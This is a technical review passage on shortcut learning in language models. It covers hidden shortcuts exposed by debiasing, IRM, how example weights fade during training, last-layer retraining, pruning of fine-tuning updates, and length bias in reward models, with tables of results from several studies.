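### Adding a second, hidden shortcut

All the experiments so far planted one main shortcut and debiased the model against it. Real datasets have several, and nobody has a complete list. Ravichander and colleagues therefore planted two shortcuts in each of six tasks and debiased BERT against only one.

In three of the tasks, the model gets two sequences of ten numbers. Depending on the task, it has to decide whether the first number in one sequence is larger than the first in the other, whether the first five numbers in one have a larger sum than the first five in the other, or whether the sum of the first five numbers in either sequence is divisible by 7, 11 or 13. The other three tasks use English sentences, and the model has to tell synonyms from antonyms, evaluate statements built with "and" and "or", or work out whom a pronoun refers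 to.

The targeted shortcut is a particular word or number. In the synonym task, both sentences normally follow the pattern "What the group hate most is the sickness". Replacing "hate" with "like" indicates entailment, and replacing it with "love" indicates non-entailment. The hidden shortcut is a match between the two texts. Each sentence may begin with "What we think" or "What we believe", and matching openings indicate entailment. The two shortcuts are independent, and some examples lack one or both.

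Ravichander and colleagues measured how often a model predicted the label that a shortcut indicated. When there are two labels and the shortcut is independent of the correct answer, a model that ignores the shortcut should score about 0.5. They supplied the probabilities that a model relying on the targeted shortcut would give, using 0.5 where that shortcut was absent, rather than training a bias-only model.

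After ordinary training, agreement with the targeted shortcut was between 0.85 and 0.99. Reweighting and product of experts reduced it to between 0.47 and 0.50 on every task. Confidence regularization was less reliable. It left agreement at 0.68 on the pronoun task and lowered it to 0.42 on the synonym task, which suggests a mild reversal. The table shows the results for the hidden shortcut, averaged over five seeds.

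| Task | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger first number | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.603 | 0.587 |
| Larger sum | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.563 |
| Divisibility | 0.687 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.760 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 |
| Logical statements | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 |
| Pronouns (commonsense) | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 |

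Reweighting and product of experts raised the models' agreement with the hidden shortcut on all six tasks, and on three of them the models followed it almost every time. All of these models would have passed a test of the targeted shortcut alone. Confidence regularization lowered reliance on the hidden shortcut on three tasks, although Ravichander and colleagues write that debiasing consistently increases it.

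Accuracy on test examples without either shortcut hardly improved. On the pronoun task, it was 50.2% after ordinary training, 51.1% with reweighting and 50.6% with product of experts, all close to chance. Accuracy on the divisibility task also stayed at about 50%. The clearest gain was on the synonym and antonym task, where product of experts raised accuracy from 67.6% to 70.1% even though the model followed the hidden shortcut every time.

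Ravichander and colleagues argue that a model relies more on the hidden shortcut when the task is harder. The pronoun and divisibility results fit this, as does the easiest number task, where accuracy stayed at 94% and agreement with the shortcut rose only to about 0.6. The logical task fits less well. After reweighting, BERT got 99.7% of its shortcut-free examples right, yet its predictions agreed with the hidden shortcut 90% of the time. So a model that can do a task without a shortcut may still follow one when it is available.

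### New reliance, or reliance that was already there?

The figures could mean that debiasing makes the model learn the hidden shortcut, as the word "switching" suggests, or that ordinary BERT had already learned it but usually followed the targeted shortcut instead. Suppose a model gives three points to the label indicated by the targeted shortcut and one point to the label indicated by the hidden shortcut. It follows the targeted shortcut whenever the two disagree, so its agreement with the hidden one is 0.5. Removing the three points raises that agreement to 1.0 without changing the hidden shortcut's weight.

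If half the test examples lack the targeted shortcut, a model that follows that shortcut where it occurs and the hidden one elsewhere would agree with the hidden one 75% of the time. Ordinary BERT scored 0.69, 0.73 and 0.75 on the three tasks it learned least well. The data may not have that mixture, but the similar scores make it plausible that debiasing uncovered much of the reliance on the hidden shortcut instead of creating it. Measuring that reliance only on examples without the targeted shortcut would distinguish the two explanations.

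*Peel, Don't Whack* analyzes a similar effect in a linear model, where each shortcut contributes its log-odds to the score. A shortcut that is right with probability ρ counts for log(ρ/(1 − ρ)). Take a real feature that is right 85% of the time and shortcuts A and B that are right 90% and 95% of the time. Their contributions are 1.73, 2.20 and 2.94. On an example where only B is misleading, the score for the correct label is

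1.73 + 2.20 − 2.94 = 0.99

so the model answers correctly. Removing A leaves 1.73 − 2.94 = −1.21, and the model gets the example wrong. Its weight on B is the same as before, but it has lost the support of A. On examples where both shortcuts mislead, removing A improves the score from −3.41 to −1.21, so the worst case gets better even though this particular group gets worse. The paper calls this the Whac-a-Mole effect.

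The analysis concerns training on edited examples, but the same result should hold for product of experts, because in this setting a calibrated bias-only model for A would remove exactly A's log-odds from the main model's score. In simulations, accuracy on each group of examples changed in the predicted direction in 99.4% of cases. When half of the training examples were edited, only 35% of the predicted losses appeared, because the model kept some weight on A.

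Both explanations have much the same consequence for the model's users, since its answers now follow a cue that nobody is measuring. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the general point that testing a model on data without a known shortcut doesn't show whether it uses features relevant to the task. BERT's small drop on HANS after Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues debiased it against hypothesis-only cues may be a milder, naturally occurring example.

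### Removing the only shortcut

Ravichander and colleagues also ran the six tasks without the hidden shortcut, to test whether BERT would learn the task when no other shortcut was available. Reweighting and product of experts again brought agreement with the targeted shortcut to about 0.5. Accuracy on examples without the shortcut changed as follows.

| Task | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
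|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger first number | 86.7 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 79.6 |
| Larger sum | 85.3 | 83.2 | 69.8 | 79.0 |
| Divisibility | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 49.9 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 72.1 | 68.4 | 70.7 | 65.8 |
| Logical statements | 99.9 | 90.0 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Pronouns (commonsense) | 50.3 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 50.0 |

Only the easiest number task clearly benefited from debiasing. On the other three tasks that BERT could learn at least partly, every method lowered accuracy, which fits the earlier concern that discounting easy examples wastes training data. The pronoun and divisibility results show that removing a shortcut does not give a model an ability it lacks. They are weaker evidence about hard tasks in general, because the training sets were small (2,080 examples for the pronoun task and 5,000 for the divisibility task).

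The paper also measures task difficulty by description length, but this measure is uninformative for the English tasks. Sending 476 two-way labels without any model takes 476 bits, and the description lengths for the three English tasks are between 461 and 480 bits. BERT had therefore learned almost nothing from 476 examples of any of them, including the logical task, which it solved with 20,000 examples.

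### Data size, label noise and shortcut frequency

Further tests on the synonym task varied the training data and added a fourth method, filtering, which deletes every example that contains the targeted shortcut. In these tests, Ravichander and colleagues made both shortcuts match the correct label 90% of the time. In the main experiments, the shortcuts seem to have matched it whenever they occurred. If so, no training example contradicted the hidden shortcut, and training did little to favor the real feature over it. Natural shortcuts have exceptions, so the near-total reliance in the main results is probably an extreme case.

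Models trained with reweighting or product of experts relied less on the targeted shortcut when they had more training data. Filtering did not need more data for this, because it removed the examples containing that shortcut. But its performance fell most as the shortcut became more frequent, because fewer examples remained for training.

As the share of wrong labels grew, models trained normally or with confidence regularization relied more on the targeted shortcut, while those trained with reweighting, product of experts or filtering relied more on the hidden one, filtering most of all. Confidence regularization did worse than the other methods in many of these conditions and sometimes barely improved on ordinary training, so its smaller effect on the hidden shortcut may partly reflect weaker debiasing.

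To test a newer model, Ravichander and colleagues repeated the English tasks with DeBERTa-large and reported largely similar behavior. The plot titles refer to the targeted shortcut but the caption refers to the hidden one, so it's unclear which result the plots confirm.

These tests differ most from ordinary practice in their bias-only model. Ravichander and colleagues supplied one that detects the targeted shortcut perfectly and doesn't detect the hidden one at all. TinyBERT, by contrast, detected both overlap and negation in MNLI. A broad weak model might also detect the hidden shortcut, in which case the loss would discourage reliance on both. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that their targeted shortcut could stand for a whole class of cues. The risk would then come from cues outside that class, including any that are too subtle for the weak model to detect but still easier to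 learn than the task. The experiments used at most two shortcuts per dataset, so they can't show how a model would divide its reliance among many.

### Using differences between datasets instead of a bias-only model

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) tries to avoid shortcuts without a model of them. It divides the training data into groups, called environments, in which a shortcut differs in strength, and penalizes predictions that would need a different adjustment in each. In its usual form, the loss is

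loss = Σₑ [*R*ₑ + λ · (d*R*ₑ/d*w*)²], evaluated at *w* = 1

where *R*ₑ is the average loss in environment *e* and *w* multiplies all the model's scores. If a token is right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, the best log-odds for it are 0.85 and 2.20. No single weight suits both, so using the token incurs a penalty.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on three text datasets, with shortcuts that came from the label, from a hidden common cause or from biased selection of examples. When the shortcut was reversed at test time, IRM beat ordinary training by 7 to 58 points in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut type, but it scored 2 to 12 points lower on data like the training set. On Amazon book reviews with tokens generated from the label, IRM raised accuracy from 11.7% to 67.2% when the shortcut was reversed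 and lowered it from 81.4% to 75.8% on data like the training set.

Grunenwald and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only a linear classifier on top, so these gains, like those from deep feature reweighting, came without any change to the representation.

In the runs that Grunenwald and colleagues used to set λ, label noise affected IRM less than it affected ordinary training. On news articles with label-generated tokens, ordinary training fell from 80.7% with no noise to 30.9% with 25% noise, while IRM rose from 73.3% to 80.5%. Ordinary training did better than IRM when the labels were clean, and it did better at every noise level when the shortcut came from a common cause.

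With more realistic cues, the gains varied. Grunenwald and colleagues also trained classifiers on short biographies in which a person's gender usually matched the stereotype of the profession, then reversed that pattern at test time. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%, slightly more than its average gain in the nine earlier combinations. The gain was smaller on film reviews with planted actors' names, a design from *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025). Morgan Freeman's name usually indicated a positive review and Adam Sandler's a negative one. With a strong penalty, IRM raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered it on unmodified reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. Names like these already carry associations from pretraining, which may make them harder to ignore without losing accuracy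 on unmodified reviews.

Grunenwald and colleagues tested each shortcut alone and did not compare IRM with methods that use a bias-only model, so their experiments don't show whether IRM avoids the shift to a hidden shortcut seen with reweighting. In principle, IRM could penalize several shortcuts at once if all of them varied between environments, but it would not penalize a hidden shortcut that was equally strong in every environment.

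Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, found a smaller benefit from IRM when they trained all of BERT on SNLI with planted tokens. When every test token indicated a wrong label, accuracy was 79.2% with ordinary training, 83.5% with IRM and 88.9% for a model trained without planted tokens, so IRM closed less than half of the gap. To apply IRM to the natural shortcuts in SNLI and MNLI, they needed environments in which those shortcuts differed in strength, which they built by sorting the examples with a bias-only model.

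## Evidence from the final layer and the weight changes

Invariant risk minimization and deep feature reweighting can both reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut while its encoder stays frozen. Debiasing a whole network might work similarly, by changing how the last layer combines the features rather than the features themselves. In the earlier notation, *f*(*x*) = *F*(*R*(*x*)), the improvement would then come from *F*. Probes show that *R* changes too, since overlap usually becomes easier to extract after debiasing, but not whether that change improves the model's answers.

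### Why the effect of example weights fades

The last layer is a linear classifier. In a task with two labels, an example's margin *m* is the score for its correct label minus the score for the other. The training data are separable if some linear classifier gets every example right. The logistic loss, log(1 + *e*^−*m*), never reaches zero, so training on separable data keeps increasing the margins. The classifier's weights grow without limit, but only their direction determines its answers. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that this direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

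For large margins the loss is almost exactly *e*^−*m*, and multiplying it by a weight *c* gives

*c* · *e*^−*m* = *e*^−(*m* − log *c*)

A weight of 9 therefore has the same effect as lowering the example's margin by log 9, or about 2.2. This reduction stays fixed while the margins keep growing, so its influence on the direction eventually disappears.

A small example shows how slowly this happens. Each training example has two numbers, a real feature and a shortcut, with signs chosen so that a positive number points to the correct label. The 90 majority examples are all (1, 2) and the 10 minority examples are all (2, −1). A classifier with weight *u* on the real feature and *v* on the shortcut has margins of *u* + 2*v* on the majority examples and 2*u* − *v* on the minority examples. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights that make both margins at least 1, which are *u* =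 0.6 and *v* = 0.2, so *v*/*u* is one third.

The two kinds of example are at right angles (1 · 2 − 2 · 1 = 0), so training on one doesn't affect the margin of the other. If both weights start at zero and the steps are very small, each margin follows

*m* + *e*^*m* = 1 + 5 · *W* · *T*

where *W* is the group's share of the total example weight and *T* is the learning rate times the number of steps. The table gives *v*/*u* for three of the objectives described earlier, with a bias-only model that gives the shortcut's label a probability of 0.9.

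| Training time *T* | Ordinary (90–10) | Reweighting (50–50) | Focal loss, γ = 2 (10–90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.55 | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.33 | −0.31 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Limit | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Early in training, the example weights determine whether the classifier relies on the shortcut, mostly ignores it or uses it in reverse. The reweighting column starts at the limit, while the other two approach it but have not reached it even after a million units of time. The classifier still uses the shortcut at the limit.

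Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove the general version in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Weights between 1/*M* and *M*, for any fixed *M*, change neither the classifier's limit nor its rate of convergence, which is proportional to 1/log *T*. They do change how close the classifier gets to the limit in a given time. It gets closest when the weights match each example's influence on the maximum-margin boundary. The two groups in the example have equal influence, so the classifier reaches the limit immediately with balanced weights.

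The effect of product of experts should fade in the same way. With two labels, a bias-only probability of 0.9 for the correct label adds 2.2 to the margin, and a probability of 0.1 subtracts 2.2. These amounts are also fixed if the bias-only model is frozen and never completely certain. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) similarly argues that, with imbalanced data, multiplying the scores becomes critical late in training, whereas earlier methods added constants to them. The argument doesn't apply to confidence regularization because its targets are never exactly 0 or 1. Its loss is lowest at finite scores, so minimizing it doesn't require the margins to grow forever.

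Example weights keep their effect if the margins stop growing. Early stopping limits the margins directly. At *T* = 1, ordinary training has reached margins of only 1.4 and 0.2, so a shift of 2.2 is still large. An L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the model's parameters to the loss, limits the margins permanently. In the example, adding 0.05 · (*u*² + *v*²) to the loss would hold *v*/*u* at 0.84 for ordinary training and −0.06 for focal loss. Example weights also have a permanent effect when the data are not separable, because the classifier then has to get some examples wrong and the weights influence which ones.

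### How quickly weights fade in real networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, looked for this fading in trained networks. They weighted one class more heavily than the other, at ratios of up to 256 to 1, so they tested weighting in general, not shortcuts. On photographs of cats and dogs, the class weights strongly affected a convolutional network's answers early in training. After 1,000 epochs, the class weights had no clear relation to how often the network answered "dog". An L2 penalty restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, did not. This fits the theory, because dropout does not keep the network's parameters small.

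They also fine-tuned BERT on a small paraphrase dataset. With the more extreme weights, the share of test pairs that BERT labeled as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle. Researchers usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four epochs, so they normally stop training debiased models long before the example weights lose their effect. The gains on HANS still stand, but the theory suggests that they depend on the length of training.

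There is more direct evidence from MNLI. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the data into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. Their method, group DRO, minimizes the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

loss = max over groups *g* of the average loss in *g*

Group DRO changes its weights during training, but it has a similar problem. A model that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so there is little to rebalance. When BERT was trained until it fit the training data almost perfectly, accuracy on the worst test group was 65.7% with ordinary training and 66.4% with group DRO. With early stopping, it was 66.0% with ordinary training and 77.7% with group DRO, though group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 points lower. A stronger L2 penalty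 did not help BERT, although it helped greatly on images.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied how models behave as they grow large enough to fit every training example. They weighted each group in inverse proportion to its size and tested models on two image datasets and synthetic data, but not on text. On CelebA, where hair color correlates with gender, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. The largest networks reached zero training error, but their worst-group test error was above 60%.

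In the two-feature example, long training made the classifier rely less on the shortcut. Long training can make a large model rely on it more, because a large model can also memorize individual examples. The maximum-margin classifier fits the training data with the smallest weights. A classifier that follows the shortcut has to memorize only the minority examples, while one that uses a noisier real feature has to memorize a fixed fraction of all the examples, which takes larger weights when the minority is small enough.

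Deleting majority examples changes this comparison, but giving them a small positive weight does not. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, well below the best result from reweighting. These findings may not apply to pretrained language models, since Pham and colleagues found that larger models did better on MNLI's worst group.

### Retraining only the last layer on text

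If ordinary training already produces the features a model needs, a new last layer should be enough to use them. To test this, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced deep feature reweighting in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They balanced the new layer's training data by keeping all of the smallest group in a held-out set and sampling the same number of examples from every other group. They then fit a logistic regression to the network's representations of these examples, repeating this with ten random samples and averaging the weights. The smallest MNLI group in the held-out set has 613 examples, so each regression used 3,678, compared with 206,175 for training the network.

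On MNLI, the new last layer raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7% and lowered its average accuracy from 82.8% to 82.1%. On CivilComments, where comments that mention an identity group are more often toxic, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6% to 70.1%, but average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. Part of these gains may come from a changed threshold, as with the second round of training on forgettable examples.

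The method requires knowing the shortcut, because someone has to label the groups in the held-out set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, examined why retraining sometimes helps even when that set is unbalanced. They first suspected that the new layer was approaching a maximum-margin classifier, but convergence was extremely slow and the margin did not track group accuracy well. The group balance of the held-out set explained most of the benefit. When it was the same as in the training set, retraining did no better than ordinary training. They explain automatic feature reweighting the same way. That method needs no group labels to fit the new layer, but it gives more weight to held-out examples that the trained network predicts poorly, which partly balances the groups.

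### Do robust methods learn better features?

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used last-layer retraining to compare the features learned by different training methods. If a robust training method learns better features, it should still outperform ordinary training after both models' last layers are retrained on the same balanced data. The table gives BERT's worst-group accuracy before and after retraining.

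| First-stage training | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.5 → 72.6 | 61.0 → 78.8 |
| Reweighting by group | 62.0 → 71.6 | 73.5 → 79.3 |
| Group DRO, full training | 70.1 → 71.8 | 70.6 → 80.2 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 73.5 → 73.3 | 80.4 → 77.3 |

Before retraining, group DRO with early stopping led ordinary training by 6 points on MNLI and 19 on CivilComments. Afterwards, it was 0.7 points ahead on MNLI and 1.5 behind on CivilComments. A new last layer did not improve group DRO's early-stopped models, which suggests that their last layers were already close to the best available. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that these methods mainly learn a better last layer. (The CivilComments scores are not comparable with those of Kirichenko and colleagues, who defined the groups differently.)

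The conclusion is less certain for MNLI. Group DRO reached 73.5% in this comparison but 77.7% in the 2019 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. The best last-layer result for an ordinarily trained BERT-base in either paper is 74.7%. Group DRO may therefore improve the features enough to add a few points when it works well, but differences in tuning could also explain the gap. The comparison also leaves out product of experts and the other methods that use a bias-only model.

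The features still matter a great deal. When Izmailov and colleagues fitted a balanced last layer to a pretrained BERT-base that had never trained on MNLI, worst-group accuracy was only 37.4%, compared with 73.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. A BERT trained on MNLI from random weights reached 45.4%, and DeBERTa-large, a stronger pretrained model, reached 84.8%. Using a better pretrained model improved the usable features far more than any robust training method did.

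Fine-tuning also made the shortcut easier to detect in the model's representations. A linear classifier for negation in the hypothesis had a worst-group accuracy of 69.9% on pretrained BERT-base and 83.6% on BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI. The fine-tuning did not include debiasing, so this result does not show what debiasing adds, but it is consistent with the probing results for negation and overlap.

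### The image results

The gains on images are larger. Kirichenko and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. A network they trained on Waterbirds without the minority images got only 38.4% on the worst group, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray. The network had learned to recognize the birds even though the background predicted the label in every training image.

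Izmailov and colleagues got 88.2% on Waterbirds by fitting a last layer to a network trained only on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. The network therefore had most of the features before any training on the task, so Waterbirds, unlike MNLI, provides little evidence about whether debiasing changes them.

Other image experiments show the limits of retraining only the last layer. ImageNet classifiers tend to recognize objects by texture. When texture and shape conflicted, Kirichenko and colleagues' network followed shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images without reliable texture raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that medical-image models remained susceptible to shortcuts after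 retraining, even where worst-group accuracy could improve.

### Cutting the smaller directions out of a fine-tuning update

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, looked for the shortcut in the weights of the whole network. They take each weight matrix after fine-tuning and subtract the same matrix from before. A singular value decomposition splits the difference into simple pieces:

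Δ*W* = *W*(fine-tuned) − *W*(base) = Σᵢ σᵢ · *u*ᵢ · *v*ᵢᵀ

Each piece detects one direction *v*ᵢ in the layer's input and responds along one direction *u*ᵢ in its output, with strength σᵢ. They add only the strongest pieces back to the base weights. For a matrix with 1,000 pieces, 10% retention means keeping the strongest 100. The procedure involves no further training.

They tested three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on CivilComments, MNLI, QQP and FEVER. For each of the 12 model-dataset pairs, they measured the gap between accuracy on majority and minority examples and chose the retention that reduced it most while lowering accuracy by less than 2 points. The gap shrank in all 12, by 23% (Gemma-3-1B on MNLI) to 68% (Qwen2.5-0.5B on CivilComments). The chosen retention was always between 5% and 20%.

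The paper's abstract describes the reduction on CivilComments as "up to 5×", which would mean removing 80% of the gap, but a 68% reduction is only about threefold. The paper also calls the method label-free, but choosing the retention this way requires knowing which examples belong to the minority. Selecting the best setting on the evaluation data also probably makes the reported reductions somewhat optimistic.

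Three controls test whether the order of the pieces matters. On CivilComments, keeping the weakest pieces made accuracy collapse faster than the gap shrank, and keeping a random selection gave results in between. The third control was LoRA, which restricts the update to a small number of directions from the start of training. At matched accuracy, LoRA left a larger gap than cutting down a full update did, so a low-rank update is not enough by itself to get the smaller gap.

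Sun and Troitskii propose that fine-tuning stores broadly useful patterns in the strongest directions and shortcuts in the weaker ones. They infer this from the effect of the cuts and did not probe the directions themselves. The weaker directions also make up a sizeable part of the update. In the layers they examined, it took 73–78% of the directions to account for 90% of the update's total squared strength. Keeping only 20% must therefore discard at least about 30% of that total, which brings the model substantially closer to its base version.

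Sun and Troitskii tested such a return on a planted shortcut, a marker added to every negative film review in the training data and to no positive ones. On test reviews where the marker carried no information, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B scored about 51%, with a gap of 83 points, while the base model scored about 88% with almost no gap. Keeping 5% of the update brought accuracy to 87% and the gap to 4 points, mostly by undoing the fine-tuning. Sun and Troitskii argue that fine-tuning could learn only the marker, but the reviews still expressed their sentiment, so it is safer to say that the marker was by far the easiest thing to learn.

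On the four natural datasets, the gap fell while accuracy barely changed, so the cuts did not undo everything the model learned in fine-tuning. But partial reversion to the base model could explain some of the reduction, and Sun and Troitskii say they cannot separate the two effects in each case. Shrinking the whole update by a constant factor would be a more direct control. The random selection comes closest to this, and its weaker results on CivilComments suggest that reversion is not the full explanation there.

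Sun and Troitskii also cut the update in only some layers, keeping 20% of its pieces in those layers. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on CivilComments, cutting only the second half of the network, or only its feed-forward layers, achieved much of the full reduction. For the same model on MNLI, and for the 7-billion-parameter model on CivilComments, cutting the update in any single part of the network was not enough. A new last layer may be able to compensate for a shortcut, but the weight changes that make a model rely on the shortcut can be spread throughout the network.

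## Reweighting in generative models and reward models

Most of the experiments so far used classifiers about the size of BERT. Current language models are far larger and generate text, so they may not use the same shortcuts or respond to debiasing in the same way. Reward models, which score answers when developers train a language model on human preferences, are a second test case. They can be just as large, but they learn from labeled pairs much as an NLI classifier does, and they have a well-known tendency to use length as a shortcut, giving longer answers higher scores.

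### HANS after fine-tuning

Large models did well on HANS in the 2026 comparison described earlier, but fine-tuning on MNLI appears to bring the shortcut back. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on a small subset of MNLI and scored them separately on the two halves of HANS.

| Model | Training | Entailed half | Non-entailed half | MNLI |
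|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 99.9 | 39.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With stated rules | 98.7 | 47.5 | 91.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 99.2 | 45.1 | 92.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | With stated rules | 99.0 | 50.3 | 92.9 |

Training "with stated rules" adds to the loss the model's loss on the same example when it follows a sentence stating the intended rule. It also subtracts, with a small weight, the loss when that sentence states a misleading rule instead.

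The evidence that fine-tuning caused the low scores is indirect. Gao and colleagues report no scores from before fine-tuning, and the earlier comparison used only a small sample of HANS. Still, a small subset of MNLI provides little training signal against the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues found that about one MNLI pair in 1,500 contradicts the rule, so a random sample of 5,000 pairs would contain about three exceptions.

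The models may still be able to tell the pairs apart. On the *d′* measure used earlier, ordinarily fine-tuned Qwen scores 2.29, compared with 1.63 for BERT, and an ideal threshold would give it about 87% accuracy on HANS. Fine-tuning may mostly have biased it toward answering "entailment" when the words overlap. The stated rules raise its *d′* only to 2.33, so their gain on the non-entailed half looks like another change of threshold. These estimates are rough, because small changes in accuracy shift *d′* a lot when accuracy on one half is close to 100%.

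Example weights have had a small effect on HANS in generative models. In *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, Kannangara and Dutta (2026) tried them in distillation, where a small student model learns to copy a larger teacher's predictions. They had a language model paraphrase each training example several times and measured the average disagreement *D* between the teacher's predictions on the different versions. They then weighted each example's copying loss by exp(−*D*/τ), where τ is a constant, so the student learns less from examples where the teacher's answer depends on the wording.

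With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the student, HANS accuracy was 51.7% after plain distillation, 52.8% with the paraphrases added, and 55.0% with both the paraphrases and the weights. With a small DeBERTa model, the paraphrases raised accuracy from 52.3% to about 61%, and the weights added only half a point. Kannangara and Dutta prove that their weights reduce the influence of surface features, but the proof assumes that the teacher's errors from these features are random, so it does not cover a systematic dataset bias such as word overlap. They report only overall accuracy, so a change of threshold could explain the HANS gains.

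Training on preferences has given mixed results. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. In *C2PO*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) report that after DPO, LLaMA-2-13B scored 57.9% on HANS and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.2%. The Qwen model also scored only 37.9% on MNLI, so its problem was probably much broader than word overlap. Their method raised the HANS scores to 95.9% and 99.6%, but its training data came partly from HANS, so these scores are weak evidence that the method would work on a shortcut it had not trained against.

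### Weights from gradients

*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* replaces the bias-only model with a score that depends on each example's gradient, the direction in which that example would push the model's parameters. The method needs a small validation set in which the shortcut does not determine the answer. It computes two quantities for each training example:

- *A* is the cosine similarity between the example's gradient and the average gradient on the validation set. A low value means that learning from the example does not help on the validation set.
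- *R* is the share of the total gradient size that comes from the tokens of the final answer instead of the reasoning before it.

With the settings the paper chose, the shortcut score and the weight are

*S* = max(0, 0.3 − *A*) + max(0, *R* − 0.5)

weight = exp(−λ*S*), with λ = 3

An example with *A* = 0.4 and *R* = 0.4 has a score of 0 and keeps its full weight. One with *A* = −0.1 and *R* = 0.7 has a score of 0.6 and a weight of 0.17.

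The method also edits the gradients. It halves the part that comes from answer tokens in examples with a high *R*. In examples with *A* below 0.3, it removes the component of the gradient along the validation gradient. This makes sense when *A* is negative, since that component then hurts performance on the validation set. But when *A* is between 0 and 0.3, the method removes the part of the gradient that would have helped.

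The experiments used a transformer with 3.2 million parameters, smaller than TinyBERT, and three synthetic tasks with 2,000 training examples each. In one task, the model must decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first number is at least 5. The table shows accuracy, averaged over the three tasks, on test examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

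| Training | Accuracy where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 19.0 |
| Example weights only | 40.1 |
| Gradient editing only | 40.5 |
| Both | 87.9 |

These figures measure reliance on the shortcut as well as accuracy. There are only two labels, so every error on these examples matches the label the shortcut predicts. The model therefore followed the shortcut on about 81% of them after ordinary training and 12% with the full method. The paper reports no probes or other internal evidence on whether the model still encodes the shortcut.

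The size of the gain is hard to interpret. According to the paper, 70% of the training examples follow the shortcut rule and 30% follow the true rule, which seems to mean that many training labels are wrong. The numbers 6 and 1, for example, would usually be labeled "at least 10". The 500 validation examples follow only the true rule, so they supply information that most of the training data contradicts. The paper does not compare the method with training directly on those 500 examples, which would be the obvious baseline. Its hyperparameter search also lists 74.2% instead of 87.9% for the same settings. The experiment was not run without the 30% of training examples that follow the true rule, so it does not show how much the method depends on them.

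### Answer length in reward models

A reward model assigns a number *r* to each answer. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred, by minimizing

loss = −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected))

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*) turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If length is the shortcut, a majority example is a pair in which people preferred the longer answer. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite earlier findings that this holds for 56–63% of pairs in open preference datasets, and that reward models amplify this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score. Around 40% of pairs therefore break the length rule, so minority examples are far more plentiful than in MNLI. A shortage of exceptions can't be the main reason that reward models learn this shortcut.

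Length is also partly a legitimate signal, since a longer answer may be more complete. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites results in which balancing the lengths in the training data weakened the correlation between length and reward but lowered overall accuracy at predicting preferences, and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favored the longer answer. Correcting for length inside the model can also strengthen the correlation between length and reward. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a probe-based correction raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 for a Llama-based model on RewardBench 2, a benchmark outside the data used to fit the probe.

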